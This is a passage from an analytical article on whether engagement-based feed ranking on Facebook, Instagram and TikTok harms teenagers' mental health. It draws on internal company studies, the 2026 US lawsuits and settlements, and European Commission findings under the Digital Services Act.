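The objection about bias is reasonable, because people who have read that Facebook is harmful may expect to feel better without it. But the academic deactivation experiments have the same weakness, and it is a reason to measure participants' expectations rather than stop the research.

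The lawyers' description of the pilot doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the effect. The effect was in the same direction as in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, but without those figures it can't make their estimate more precise. Like that experiment, the pilot tested leaving Facebook, not changing how Facebook ranks posts.

The plaintiffs also accuse Meta of lying to the US Senate in December 2020. Senators had asked whether the company could determine if increased use of its platform among teenage girls correlated with signs of depression, and Meta answered "No". The pilot alone doesn't disprove that answer, since the lawyers describe it as a test of taking a break from Facebook and report no separate result for girls. The lawyers also cite the 2019 research, in which young people blamed Instagram for their anxiety and depression.

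### What unhappy teenagers saw on Instagram

A later Meta study linked teenagers' feelings to the posts they had seen. Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025) revealed the study, citing an internal document. According to the Deccan Chronicle's copy of the story, Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year about how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Researchers then reviewed a sample of the posts each teenager had seen over three months.

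The 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies saw more "eating disorder adjacent" content than the rest did (10.5% of what they saw, compared with 3.3%). This category included posts that prominently showed chests, buttocks or thighs, and posts that judged people's bodies.

Posts that Meta classed as mature themes, risky behaviour, or violence and suffering made up 27% of what the unhappier group saw, almost twice the share for other teenagers, according to a Chinese-language summary by the journalist 段智恆. According to the same summary, the body-focused posts did not break Instagram's rules, and Meta's researchers described the findings as correlational and noted that some teenagers might have looked for such posts. Stone said the study showed Meta's commitment to understanding young people's experiences, and that the company was working to match what teenagers see to the standard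 of a PG-13 film.

The study confirms that unhappy teenagers' feeds differ from other teenagers' feeds, based on the posts they saw rather than their memories of them. This is a correlation, so it can't show whether the posts made them unhappy or unhappiness drew them to the posts. Meta could help separate these explanations by checking how many of the posts were recommended and how many came from accounts the teenagers followed. It could also remove recommended posts of this kind for a random half of teenagers and repeat the survey. The new survey should include a depression questionnaire, since feeling bad about one's body is not the same as being depressed.

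### Meta's documents on ranking

Like X, Meta ranks posts by a weighted sum of predicted actions, such as resharing a post or watching more than 95% of a video. According to the school districts' brief, the system scores each post separately, without considering the overall sequence. If so, it does not lower a diet video's score for coming after 49 others in the same evening, even though many young people find such repetition harmful. One employee wrote that "we literally are optimizing teens feeds for engagement".

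According to an internal document, switching from a chronological to a ranked Facebook feed increased daily time in the app by 40%. This allows a rough estimate of the harm ranking could do by keeping people online. Someone who would spend 30 minutes a day on a chronological feed would spend 42 on a ranked one. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, spending 37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook came with a benefit of 0.060 SD. If every minute mattered equally, 12 extra minutes would do about 0.02 SD of harm. This estimate excludes any harm from the posts that ranking selects, and a teenager who scrolls until 3 a.m. could be harmed much more than the average user.

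### TikTok's tests of its own safeguards

TikTok has reportedly run an experiment much closer to the one researchers need. It changed its algorithm to keep people from repeatedly seeing harmful subjects, but withheld the change from about 10% of users, according to *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026), citing an internal document obtained by Bloomberg. TikTok aimed to measure engagement, and the users denied the change included about 15 million Americans, according to *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026).

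One of them was a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok's review found that he had viewed more than 7,500 videos in his last two weeks. Of these, 73% featured sadness or personal struggles, and 10% broke the company's rules on normalising suicide or self-harm. The review concluded that the protections "did not take effect on this user by design". These records show how extreme a feed can become, but we can't tell from one person's history whether he would have lived with a different feed, or how much of his feed the change would have removed.

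The full experiment could answer the second question by comparing what people saw with and without the change. It could also have measured the effect on depression. If 1% of the 15 million Americans without the change and 1% of the 135 million with it had completed a questionnaire, TikTok could have detected an average difference as small as about 0.008 SD, less than a tenth of the smallest difference the larger experiment on X could detect without adjustment. But deliberately withholding a safeguard from children is hard to justify. A company could get similar evidence by introducing the safeguard gradually, in random order, and stopping the comparison as soon as a benefit became clear.

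New York's attorney general alleges that TikTok also tested a fake version of "Algo Refresh", a tool for resetting recommendations. In 2023, thousands of people, including children, allegedly switched on the fake tool, which did not change their feeds. TikTok allegedly compared their time on the app and the advertising revenue they generated with those of people who had the working tool (Novak Jones (2026), in *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*). A TikTok product manager had objected that a placebo "completely conflicts with" a feature meant to give people control. TikTok broadly denies New York's allegations and said that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features.

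### The American trials of 2026

Section 230, a US federal law from 1996, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Meta argues that any harm came from such content, so plaintiffs focus on design features such as notifications, endless scrolling and ranking. Ranking is hard to separate from content, because any harm it caused would come largely through the posts it selects.

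On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for designing addictive services that had damaged a young woman's health when she was a child. Campaigners welcomed the verdict, as they had one in New Mexico the day before (Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026)). In June a judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026)). Meta appealed in July (ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026)).

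Several later cases ended without a verdict. A teenager in Florida settled with YouTube, TikTok and Snap, then dropped his case against Meta days before the trial (Constantin, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*, 2026). In August a group of states took Meta to trial in a federal court in California. Meta soon agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its protections for children to settle claims by 47 states (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). The deal came before Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was due to testify (Associated Press, *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026).

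In September TikTok agreed to pay Alabama up to $300 million and change how the app works for teenagers there. The most recent trial ended in October, when Meta settled with a teenager who blamed Instagram and Facebook for harming her mental health (Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026)). Companies may settle to avoid the cost of a trial or the risk of losing, so settlements are poor evidence about what caused anyone's illness.

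### The European Commission's findings

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission, which enforces the law, has issued several preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta in 2026. The companies can still contest them.

In February the Commission made a preliminary finding against TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026)). TikTok called the Commission's account "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026)). In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary conclusion about Instagram and Facebook (NL Times' *Addictive design* (2026)). That month it also objected to the settings on minors'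 TikTok accounts and said the app should stop recommending minors' videos to other users.

The European Commission's preliminary finding of 6 November deals most directly with ranking. The Commission argues that the more someone interacts with videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more such videos TikTok recommends, and that this repetition can harm vulnerable adults and minors (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026).

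According to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026), European Commission investigators obtained TikTok's internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day", to show the effect of repetition. They concluded that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while, much as the teenagers in the Bristol interviews had described. The Commission keeps its test methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how strong the effect is.

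The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want instead of on signals such as viewing time. Its KIDS Act, proposed in September, would ban platforms from relying solely on engagement to recommend content to children. No experiment has tested whether such a change would reduce depression.

A platform can break the Digital Services Act by failing to assess a risk properly, even if the risk turns out to be small, so a final decision against TikTok would not establish how many users its feed had made ill.

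### Why a verdict doesn't measure an average effect

In an American civil case, the plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not contributed to the harm. The finding concerns one person and can differ from the average effect on users.

Suppose ranking raises the symptoms of five people in every 1,000 by 1 SD and affects nobody else. All five could deserve to win in court, yet the average effect would be 0.005 SD, far too small for the experiment on X to detect.

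Suppose instead that ranking raises everyone's symptoms by 0.1 standard deviations (SD). If 100 people in every 1,000 would have scored above a depression cut-off without ranking, about 119 will do so with it. Ranking would account for 19 of the 119, but nobody could tell which 19. For any one of the 119, the chance that ranking made the difference is only about 16%, well short of "more likely than not". A jury would need evidence about the plaintiff's own life to conclude otherwise, and without it all 19 could lose their lawsuits.

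Verdicts also cover several design features at once. The school districts' lawyers argue that the districts don't have to measure particular students' use or rule out every other cause. A court may accept this when deciding whether a company should pay, but to find out how much ranking changes depression, researchers have to compare people whose feeds differ only in ranking.
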